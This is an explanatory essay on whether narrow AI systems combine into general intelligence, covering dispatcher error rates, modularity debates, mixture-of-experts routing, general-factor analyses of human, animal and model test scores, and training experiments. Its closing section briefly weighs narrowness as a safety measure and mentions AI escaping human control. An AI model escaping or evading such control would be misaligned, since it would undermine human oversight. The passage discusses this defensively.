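A system can handle more tasks by combining several narrow programs, each with its own job, with a dispatcher that decides which program handles each input. For example, a nature reserve's app might have one program for bird photographs, one for bat calls and one for tree diseases.

Suppose each specialist gets 95% of its own cases right, and the dispatcher picks the right specialist 90% of the time. If the wrong specialist always fails, the app succeeds on 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of requests. It succeeds less often on jobs that need several steps. To deal with a sick tree, for example, the app might have to identify the tree, identify the fungus, find a treatment, check that it won't harm roosting bats and write a notice for visitors. If one mistake ruins the job, the app completes only 46% of such five-step jobs.

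| Dispatcher | Specialists | One step | Five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 46% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% | 94% | 74% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 77% |

In this example, a perfect dispatcher would help much more than perfect specialists would. An app that could detect and correct its own mistakes would score higher than any of these figures, but some part of the app would also have to do the checking.

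An app that sends each request to one of several specialist systems can do only the tasks those specialists can do. Its dispatcher is a classifier whose categories are the specialists, so it also has the open-set problem of handling inputs that fit no category. It will send a request to settle a dispute with a neighbouring farmer to the closest match, even if no specialist can handle it.

An app that chains specialists together can do more than one that sends each request to a single specialist. A hundred specialists allow 100⁵, or ten billion, different five-step sequences, and some of these would do jobs the app's builders never had in mind. But to find the right sequence for an unfamiliar job, the dispatcher would have to plan, which is much harder than sorting requests into a hundred groups.

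### Fodor's triangles and squares

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the dispatcher problem to argue against the idea that the human mind consists entirely of specialised modules, which he attributed to Cosmides and Tooby, among others. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* sets out Fodor's argument.

Suppose a mind has only two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for squares. Each module responds only to items with the right tag, so something must tag the items first. If one mechanism tags both shapes, it handles a wider range of inputs than either module and so is less specialised than they are. If separate mechanisms tag triangles and squares, something must already have sent each shape to the right mechanism, and the same question arises about whatever did the sending. So either the mind contains something less specialised than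 its modules, or the series of sorting mechanisms never ends.

Fodor considered whether the senses might sort inputs among specialised modules. That could work if every category looked or sounded different, but he thought this very unlikely for most of the things people think about. Cosmides and Tooby, for example, had proposed a module for detecting cheats that operates only when people are exchanging favours or goods. No colour or sound marks such an exchange. Fodor thought that recognising one required drawing conclusions from subtle cues, and that specialised modules would be bad at this.

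Clarke doubts that this takes so much thought. Someone buying a used car doesn't have to work out that the salesman might cheat her, and a mind that reasoned about every such detail would soon get stuck. He also points out that Cosmides and Tooby never claimed the mind was entirely modular, and he accepts that some part of it may bring everything together.

Fodor's argument also proves less than it may seem to, because a mechanism can be less specialised than a triangle module without being general. A mechanism that only counted corners could sort triangles from squares. A hospital's telephone operator can put callers through to a surgeon without knowing any surgery. Similarly, the dispatcher for 1,000 specialists must accept 1,000 kinds of request but needn't be able to carry any of them out. *On the input problem for massive modularity* finds nothing incoherent in a wholly modular mind.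 It accepts that sorting inputs is a real practical problem, but argues that every theory of the mind faces it.

### Modules that choose their own work

Another reply to Fodor is that a mind might not need a dispatcher. In *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, the anthropologist Clark Barrett describes a model in which all information goes into a common pool. Each module takes whatever fits its template, as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape, and returns its result to the pool for other modules to use. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban compare this to eyes and ears. Light and sound reach both, but eyes process only light and ears only sound, so nothing has to direct each signal to the right organ.

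The enzyme model does stop Fodor's regress, but it moves the difficulty into the modules, because each one now has to ignore every input it isn't meant to handle. Suppose an app has 1,000 specialists, and each wrongly claims 1% of the requests meant for others. Each request will then receive about ten false claims, and something will have to choose between them. To reduce this to one false claim for every ten requests, each specialist could wrongly claim only one in 10,000 of the others' requests. Eyes easily ignore sound because it has no effect on them, but a bird classifier can mislabel a teapot as a robin. *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) also argues that the model avoids the regress only by accepting serious drawbacks.

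Barrett and Kurzban also define specialisation in a way that makes Fodor's conclusion less damaging. They call a mechanism domain-specific if we can specify the format of the inputs it accepts. On this definition, even a rule of logic that works only on if–then statements is specialised, although those statements can be about anything. So is a large language model, because it accepts only tokens. A system can be specialised in this sense and still handle any subject, so this isn't what people mean when they call a bird classifier narrow.

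Even perfect sorting would leave each module with only part of a problem. In *On Fodor's Problem*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that language can join the parts. His example is a person looking for a toy. One module's output is that the toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left, and another's is that it is by the blue wall. The language faculty combines these into a sentence about a long blue wall. The person then hears this sentence as inner speech, and all the modules can use it as input. Their conclusions can go through the same cycle.

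Carruthers presents this as a sketch, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) treats it as a possible solution that some philosophers doubt. If it is right, the language faculty does only one kind of work, but on material from every subject. Each module could also build on the others' results, so the modules would do much more than process what a dispatcher sends them.

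### Descartes's organs and Block's conversations

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that nobody could make a general machine out of special-purpose parts. He accepted that a machine might do some things as well as people do, or better. But he thought its organs would need a different arrangement for each action, whereas human reason is a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation. He concluded that no machine could in practice contain enough different organs to act in all the circumstances of life as reason enables us to. He expected conversation to expose the difference, because a machine might utter words but could not give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it.

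In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, much like Maudlin's table of questions and answers, that overcame this shortage. Its programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that fits into a set time, such as an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. It converses as sensibly as a person, yet Block thought that it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. This is similar to Chollet's point that a program's skill may show only its developers' intelligence. In effect, Block's machine has one specialist for each conversation and a dispatcher that chooses between them by matching text.

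No one could build it. If the judge types only 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each, there are already 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block didn't think the size mattered, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as just the capacity to respond sensibly. Under that definition, any conceivable machine with that capacity is intelligent, even if nobody can build it. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied in 2007 that size does matter if we treat a conversation as evidence. A machine that fits in the universe can't store an answer for everything, so if it keeps up a long and varied conversation, it must produce its answers in some more compact way.

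Shieber's reply does not refute Block's objection to the definition, but it explains why good conversation is still evidence that an actual machine has more than a list.

The arithmetic also shows that Descartes's argument fails where it assumes that every new kind of action needs its own organ. That assumption holds for Block's table and for specialist systems that a dispatcher selects between, but not for parts that can use each other's results.

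### Three units and a staircase lamp

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of nerve cells. Each cell in the model is either on or off, and it switches on if enough of its exciting inputs are on and none of its inhibiting inputs are. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these cells can compute any finite expression in the logic of "and", "or" and "not". With an unlimited tape for memory, the networks can compute anything a Turing machine can.

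A slightly more flexible version, the threshold unit, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. It can only sort inputs into two categories, which makes it about as narrow as a system can be.

A single unit that turns on when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold can't correctly control a staircase lamp with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. The lamp should be on when exactly one switch is up, a rule known as exclusive-or. Call each switch 1 when it is up and 0 when it is down, and suppose the unit gives the switches weights a and b and has a threshold t. The lamp must be off when both switches are down, so t must be greater than 0. It must be on when either switch alone is up, so a and b must each be at least t. Then a + b is at least 2t, which is more than t, so any weights that work for the other cases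 leave the lamp on when both switches are up.

Boosting also fails when each classifier looks at only one switch. It needs classifiers that do better than guessing, and if all four positions count equally, each of these is right exactly half the time.

Three units can do it if two of them feed the third:

- Unit A switches on if at least one switch is up.
- Unit B switches on only if both are up.
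- Unit C switches on if A is on and B is off.

| Top switch | Bottom switch | A | B | C (the lamp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same three units also add two binary digits. C gives the last digit of the sum and B gives the digit to carry, so 1 + 1 gives 10, which is two in binary. A circuit of 448 threshold units can add any two 64-digit binary numbers. A table of the answers would need about 3 × 10³⁸ entries, one for every pair of numbers, and Descartes's account would require a separate organ for each entry.

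Narrow systems can combine into a whole that can do things that none of them can do alone, and there is no limit in principle on how capable the whole might be.

But this competence comes mostly from the wiring and very little from the units. If C switched on only when both A and B were on, the same three parts would make a lamp that needs both switches up. A hundred units that each take two inputs from the other 99 can be wired in more than 10³⁶⁸ ways, and almost all of them do nothing useful, so a useful one has to be found. McCulloch and Pitts worked out their wirings by hand. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a training method that adjusts all the weights in a network a little at a time to reduce its errors. Exclusive-or was one of their examples.

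A finished network may still be narrow. The 448 units can only add, and someone would have to rewire them to recognise herons. Backpropagation can find the weights for a bird classifier or for a network that plays Go, so it is much more general than many of the networks it produces. People still have to supply the examples and specify what counts as an error.

### Do a language model's "experts" have subjects?

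Many of the largest language models are mixture-of-experts models, a name that suggests a team of specialists with a dispatcher. If they worked that way, the most general AI systems in use would support Kilov's idea of an archipelago of experts.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, explain how such a model works. A language model processes each token through a series of layers. In an ordinary model, all the numbers in a layer take part every time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several smaller networks, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score, converts the scores to shares with softmax and keeps only the highest. The layer's output is

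y = Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x)

where x is the row of numbers that represents the token, gᵢ(x) is expert i's share, Eᵢ(x) is its output, and the sum runs over the chosen experts. If two experts have the highest shares, 50% and 30%, the layer adds half of one's output to three-tenths of the other's. The next layer has its own router and experts, and chooses again.

This design is meant to save computation, since a model may use as little as 2% of its parameters on each token. A layer that picks four experts out of 32 has 35,960 possible selections, so two words in the same sentence can easily go to different sets of experts.

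The experts develop their specialities while training together with the router, as in the translation model that Drexler described. Researchers have disagreed about how the experts divide the work, and four papers from 2026 address the question.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to describe what hundreds of experts do, then tested the descriptions on new text. Most experts seemed to perform small operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. The study found that experts don't specialise in broad subjects such as biology or simply respond to particular tokens.

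Lasy and colleagues found less order in the topics each expert handled. For each expert, they took the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group. The average was about 11 groups in each of the two models tested. Random assignment would have given about 17, so the experts had some coherence, but each covered many unrelated topics.

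They offer two explanations. The first is that topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The second is that developers usually train the router to use all the experts equally, so if a batch of training text is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread medical tokens over many experts.

These two results partly conflict, though their different methods may explain some of this. Herbst and colleagues looked for text on which an expert had a large effect, while Lasy and colleagues looked for what made the router select an expert. These can differ because the router can select an expert that contributes almost nothing.

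Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied the neurons, or individual units, that make up each expert. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to a given kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. The sets of neurons for two samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds. Random sets would overlap by about 6%.

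The models have parts that specialise by subject, but each expert contains neurons for several subjects, in unequal numbers. The router tends to send text on a subject to experts with more than their share of that subject's neurons. This tendency was weak in one model, at four percentage points, and strong in another, at 26. Format also mattered, as multiple-choice questions and open-ended exercises with similar content shared only about 35% of their most important neurons.

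*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) gives a reason not to expect the experts in a mixture-of-experts model to divide their work by human subject. The router groups tokens by how similar the model's internal representations of them are, and unless developers train for it, that similarity need not match a human idea of similar subjects.

This makes mixture-of-experts models poor evidence that enough specialists together make up a general intelligence. In Kilov's archipelago, an engineer could remove the module for retinal diseases and use it by itself. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model can't be used that way, because it never could do a whole task. It turns one row of numbers into another, which only the rest of the same network can use. The whole network produces the model's range of abilities, just as the 448 units together perform addition.

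### The router that came with GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used a router to choose between models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model took the harder ones. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the task needed tools, and what users asked for, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on signals such as which answers people preferred and when they switched models themselves.

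The router in a mixture-of-experts model chooses among parts of one network for every token in every layer. GPT-5's router chose between complete models, each of which could attempt almost any request, so its mistakes did much less harm than they would have with narrow specialists. Suppose the reasoning model gets 95% of hard questions right, the fast model gets 60%, and the router sends 90% of hard questions to the reasoning model. Then 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 91.5%, of the answers are right, compared with 85.5% if the wrong specialist always fails. For a task with five such steps that must all be right, the success rate is 64% instead of 46%.

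Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that many critics blamed the router for the poor reception. The routing matters for claims about AGI because a bad answer from the fast model was little evidence of what the reasoning model could do. But the router added almost nothing to the range of tasks GPT-5 could handle. It mainly saved time and computing power, and users who could choose a model themselves didn't need it.

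OpenAI said at the time that it planned to merge the two models. In November 2025, Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1, which kept a router but also had a fast model that could choose when to reason before answering. This moved part of the router's job into one of the models it chose between.

### When a new task arrives

Testing a combined system on a new task shows where its generality lies. Suppose the nature reserve wants to tell callers whether the caterpillar they have just touched is dangerous, and nobody has prepared any of its systems for this.

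| How the parts combine | What the whole gains | What the new task requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They vote on one question | Fewer mistakes at the same task | Somebody trains a new set of voters |
| A dispatcher chooses one | The sum of the parts' tasks | Somebody builds a specialist and adds it to the list |
| Some feed others | Abilities that no part has | Somebody, or a training method, finds a new wiring |
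| They train together as one network | Whatever the training produces | Perhaps only a description of the task |

Every way of combining narrow systems except voting can enlarge the range of tasks they handle. With a dispatcher, which sends each task to a specialist, the range grows by only one task for each specialist added. Connecting the parts to one another allows much faster growth, but a finished network is general only if its connections let it handle tasks nobody designed it for. Some networks trained as a whole can do this. For example, a large language model could ask a caller about a caterpillar's hairs and colours and give sensible advice, although its developers never designed it to answer questions about caterpillars.

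Drexler's development service builds narrow systems itself, and the mind described in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* creates narrow methods as it needs them. Every method such a system uses could be narrow, but the procedure that selects, creates and combines them could not be, because it has to work out what an unfamiliar problem requires.

Sorting triangles from squares, as in Fodor's example, takes very little intelligence, and so does sending a known kind of request to a known specialist. Recognising that no specialist fits, and then finding a combination that does or building something new, takes much more. This is a better argument than Fodor's for having a general system coordinate the narrow ones.

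Many AI agents already have this structure, with a language model that decides when to use a calculator, a map or an image classifier. If the reserve removed the bird classifier from such an agent, the agent would get worse at identifying birds. If it removed the language model, the tools would still work, but somebody at the reserve would have to decide which to use for the caterpillar.

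## Whether abilities come together or separately

A language model that can advise a caller about an unfamiliar caterpillar can usually also summarise a contract and fix a computer program. These abilities may depend on a common core, such as one good way of reasoning, or they may be separate abilities that developers trained into the same model.

If abilities share a core, a system that isn't limited to one task will tend to manage many others, so a system that meets the non-specialisation criterion may also be close to meeting the criterion of human-level breadth. If they don't, developers have to add abilities separately, and a system could keep gaining them while covering little of the human range.

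### Marks in French and English

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. The correlation between their marks in French and English, for example, was 0.67. A correlation of 1 means two sets of marks rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The correlation of 0.67 means that English marks account for about 45% of the variance in French marks and leave 55% unexplained. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation (0.67² ≈ 0.45), not the correlation itself. If a pupil does better than 84% of the class in English, the best guess is that she does better than about 75% of it in French.

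Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, called g. In his model, a pupil's mark in each subject depends on g and on something specific to that subject. If g is all that two subjects have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with g. French correlated 0.88 with g, so English would need to correlate about 0.76 with g to give the correlation of 0.67 between the two subjects (0.88 × 0.76 ≈ 0.67).

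Later research has confirmed the pattern many times. The general factor, g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores on varied tests (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Sets of tests that psychologists designed independently give almost the same factor, with correlations above 0.95. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) adds that g predicts school achievement, job performance and even health better than specific abilities do.

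Krakauer distinguishes a statistical g, which summarises the correlations, from a causal g, a single capacity that produces them. The statistical g is well established, but this does not show that a causal g exists in the brain. There has been a serious alternative explanation for the correlations for more than a century.

### A hundred processes and no common core

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that tests could correlate without any general factor. Suppose a mind has 100 small processes, and how well a person does one is unrelated to how well she does any other. Each test draws on 60 of them at random, and her score is the sum of how well she does each one. Two tests will then share 60 × 60 / 100, or 36, processes on average. That is 36 of the 60 behind each score, so the expected correlation is 36/60, or 0.6.

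That is close to Spearman's 0.67, yet the tests have no common core. In a set of ten such tests, each process has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of being used in all ten, so on average fewer than one of the 100 processes is. A psychologist who analysed the scores would still find a large general factor. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, would account for about 64% of the total. If each test drew on 40 processes instead of 60, it would account for about 46%, which is within the usual range for people.

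Thomson's model also shows that abilities can come together without a core. If a machine masters every process that one test uses, how many of another test's processes it has already mastered depends on the size of the pool from which the tests draw their 60 processes.

| Processes in the pool | Share of a new test already mastered after one test | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
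| 100 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 12% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

If tasks draw on a pool of 100 processes, a machine that had learned three tasks would have nearly everything it needed for a fourth, but if the pool held 10,000, its makers would have to start from scratch on almost every task. The amount of overlap between tasks therefore matters more to the dispute about generality than whether one process is used in all of them.

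In another model, abilities don't have to overlap at the start. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that separate processes strengthen each other as a child develops. For example, a child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. On this account, the general factor results from learning rather than causing it. If so, there would be little reason to expect a general factor in a machine whose abilities don't help each other during training.

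### Mice, chimpanzees and border collies

If a general factor appeared only in people, it might depend on language or schooling. Burkart and colleagues reviewed tests of other animals and found the best evidence for a general factor in mice. In a standard set of five tasks, a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, find its way through a maze, tell smells apart and navigate in water. The first factor usually accounts for 30–40% of the variance in rodents' scores. Mice that scored highly on it also did better at reasoning tasks, such as working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item meant. Training mice's working memory raised their scores.

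These percentages look similar to the human ones, but they mean less when there are only a few tasks. Even if five tasks were unrelated, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variance, and chance would push it higher in a small group. One study of 56 mice found 38%, which corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.2 between tasks.

The evidence from apes conflicts. One team gave 16 physical and social tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and found no single general factor (g) in either group. Another team gave 13 of those tests to 99 chimpanzees and did find one. The results were stable when the team retested 86 of the animals two years later. Two-year-olds learn a great variety of things, so the lack of a general factor in the children is a reason not to use g as a test for general intelligence.

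Burkart and colleagues conclude that the studies are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, though they want more checks, especially for primates. They describe an animal's mind as a mixture of built-in modules and learned skills that have become automatic. A digging wasp interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva has to restart the whole sequence, which suggests a built-in routine. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. That difference must come from learning, although the finished skill is as quick and effortless as an instinct. General learning can therefore produce a narrow skill, as it does in human experts.

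Several critics replied in the same journal. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and so can't tell us how the mind works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, also question the practice of ranking species by cognitive ability. Arden had earlier co-written a study of 68 border collies that found a general factor accounting for 17% of the variation, so the dispute isn't about whether such correlations exist. *“Birdbrains” should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017) argues that the review relies too heavily on mammals. The review's table of experiments lists three bird studies, each with 11 to 21 birds.

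Thomson's arithmetic supports the critics' main point, because independent processes can produce a positive correlation between every pair of tests. But the correlations are evidence against the simple view that an animal has a separate module for each task and that the quality of each module is unrelated to the quality of the others.

### One factor in AI models' scores

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this with 591 language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models, and Krakauer analysed the 19 for which he had complete results. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) took scores from a leaderboard in July 2026, including scores on four benchmarks meant to represent paid work or tool use. Some of Zhu's 96 entries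 are the same model at different reasoning settings.

| Analysis | Test-takers | Benchmarks | Variance in the first factor or component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The methods differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. All four figures are higher than those usually found for people. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI reported a lower figure, about half, from a more varied set of benchmarks created since 2023.

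Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors there are. One group found three factors in 29 models, and another found eight in 60 models. Zhu points out that such counts depend on the rule for keeping a factor as much as on the data. The work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. A simple average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in the work scores. Three factors predicted 81%, but this improvement disappeared with some prediction methods.

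Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from the other end. They assumed that one number could describe a model's capability, and then checked how well that assumption fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, which gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. They put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula would give GPT-4 23% and GPT-5 88%.

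The single number worked well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Ho and colleagues don't believe that one number fully describes a model, and some of the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its second component, which it named "Claudiness". Models that rank high on it are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

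### What size, date and shared training can explain

AI models' abilities can correlate because newer models tend to be better at everything. A sample covering several years will therefore show strong correlations even if developers improved each ability separately. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

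Release date explains part of the general factor. In Zhu's data, it accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on the leading factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, that factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to estimate the change precisely, and the uncertainty interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. A similar correction by Krakauer reduced his figure from 90% to 77%. However, if developers had been improving a real common core from year to year, adjusting for date would remove much of that improvement too.

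Differences in model size can also make benchmark scores correlate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that one general factor closely followed the number of parameters. When Kearns removed the improvement expected from scale, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Larger models may reason better on every subject, or they may have room for more separate abilities, and either would make their scores rise together.

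Models also share much of their training. Developers use overlapping collections of internet text, and they all know which benchmarks their customers will look at. People who take psychologists' tests have usually not spent months preparing for them.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. Either world could produce these correlations, since developers in the contingent world improve every ability at once. Claudiness is modest evidence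 for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as he accepts. When he subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24.

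That average is much weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because the subtraction produces it. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so what remains of each model's five scores has to add up to roughly zero. A high remainder on one benchmark requires low ones elsewhere, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The pairs whose correlations stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53).

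Factor analysis can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, or a gap that all the models share, such as the zero that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. A first factor that explains 80% of the variance therefore shows how models differ from each other, but very little about how much of the human range any of them covers.

### Networks that needed broad training for a narrow task

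Researchers can't tell by comparing finished models whether abilities come together because of a common core or because of shared training, but they can control what a small network learns. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether a network can learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone.

Each of their examples contained 64 random binary digits and four switches. Each switch stood for four positions among the digits, and the network had to learn which ones. If one switch was on, the network had to determine whether that switch's four positions held an odd or an even number of 1s. If all four were on, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together.

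When the networks trained on the four small tasks as well as the large one, 27 out of 40 learned the large task within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. When they trained on the large task alone, none of the 40 learned it within two billion, even though every example was from that task, compared with only a fifth of the examples in the broad training.

The reason is probably that the large task offers no partial credit, so a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the small tasks only has to combine four answers. Networks with two hidden layers learned the large task faster than those with one, which fits this explanation because the first layer can work out the small answers and the second can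 combine them.

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Their training was also broad only in a limited sense, because all the extra tasks were parts of the large one. The experiment makes it plausible that a coding model has to learn some logic and English first, but it is no evidence that the model needs to learn Roman history.

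They also tried to make broad networks narrow by removing neurons. In small networks that had learned two unrelated groups of tasks, the neurons for the two groups were often mixed together. After the researchers removed as many neurons as they could without losing one skill, a little retraining could often bring back some of the other. An extra stage of training that penalised the network for spreading a skill over many neurons solved this problem in these networks.

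Researchers tried to strip a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, of everything except its ability to predict Python code. Removing neurons and then retraining took less data than training a small model from scratch. But removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python, so they did not find a separate set of Python neurons. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that certain neurons in mixture-of-experts models specialise by subject. Perhaps such neurons exist, but other neurons can learn to do the same job during retraining.

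Michaud and colleagues connect these results to the nature of intelligence. If a model's generality comes from a large collection of separate mechanisms, it should be possible to copy the mechanisms for a single task into a small, capable specialist model. If its generality comes from one unified algorithm, a specialist as strong as the general model may be hard to build.

### Gato's 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato was a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed and colleagues reported that it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. This was striking evidence at the time that one network could hold many abilities. But Gato had learned those tasks from examples of each one, so its breadth came mostly from the number of tasks it was trained on. When the researchers trained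 it further on new tasks, its earlier training helped with some but not others.

A language model that could control a robot without having trained on robots would be better evidence that competence spreads between domains. Even a modest success rate would count, because an ability can transfer to a new domain without being strong there.

### Blue cars, red cars and Go

Some researchers hope to make AI safer by keeping it narrow. Michaud and colleagues give several reasons this might work. A narrow system may lack dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, and it may be easier to understand and verify. Acting independently in the world also takes a wide range of skills, so a collection of narrow tools might be less likely to escape human control.

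Some abilities can be hard to separate. According to a well-known argument in writing on AI alignment, asking for an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things may be like asking for one that can drive blue cars but not red ones. A system that can drive any blue car has to cope with bends and road surfaces that nobody listed in advance, and red cars meet the same range of them, even though they look different, go to different places and never meet exactly the same problems. To stop the system from driving red cars, its designers would have to add a special barrier, and if that barrier failed, the system would drive red cars very well.

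The opposite mistake is to think that every skill needs a general mind. AlphaGo played Go at a superhuman level with no general ability at all, though some people had seriously predicted that Go would require it. Taken to the extreme, this view would imply that a program can't play noughts and crosses without an algorithm deep enough to do anything a person can.

Whether narrowness protects anyone depends on how closely a system's intended skill is related to the dangerous one. Finding a security flaw to repair it is almost the same work as finding it to exploit it, so those abilities come together. Playing Go is very different from designing a toxin. Many important pairs lie somewhere in between, and people who believe abilities share a strong common core tend to expect these pairs to be closely related.

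When two skills are closely related, leaving the dangerous one out of training gives little protection, so developers have to control who uses the system, monitor what it does and test whether their safeguards hold. When the skills are only distantly related, developers can rely on the system lacking the dangerous one. AlphaGo, for example, needs no safeguards against making phone calls because it can't make them.

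Correlations between benchmark scores can't show how closely two particular abilities are related, because they also reflect differences in the models' size, release date and training. A more direct test would be to train a model on a harmless skill and measure how much further training it needs to learn a dangerous one. If a few hundred examples are enough, the model's narrowness is no reason to think it is safe.

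The experiments with switches add a difficulty, because if a useful narrow skill can only be learned through broad training, developers have to build the broader system first and then remove what they don't want. In the Python experiment, Michaud and colleagues measured only how well the smaller models predicted Python, not whether they had lost other skills. A small model that is good at one job may still be able to do others, or may relearn them quickly.

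Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent AI systems in any particular domain are now general ones, so a company that insists on a specialised system may have to accept a weaker product. Keeping every tool narrow also does little to keep the whole system narrow if somebody connects the tools to a language model that can plan.
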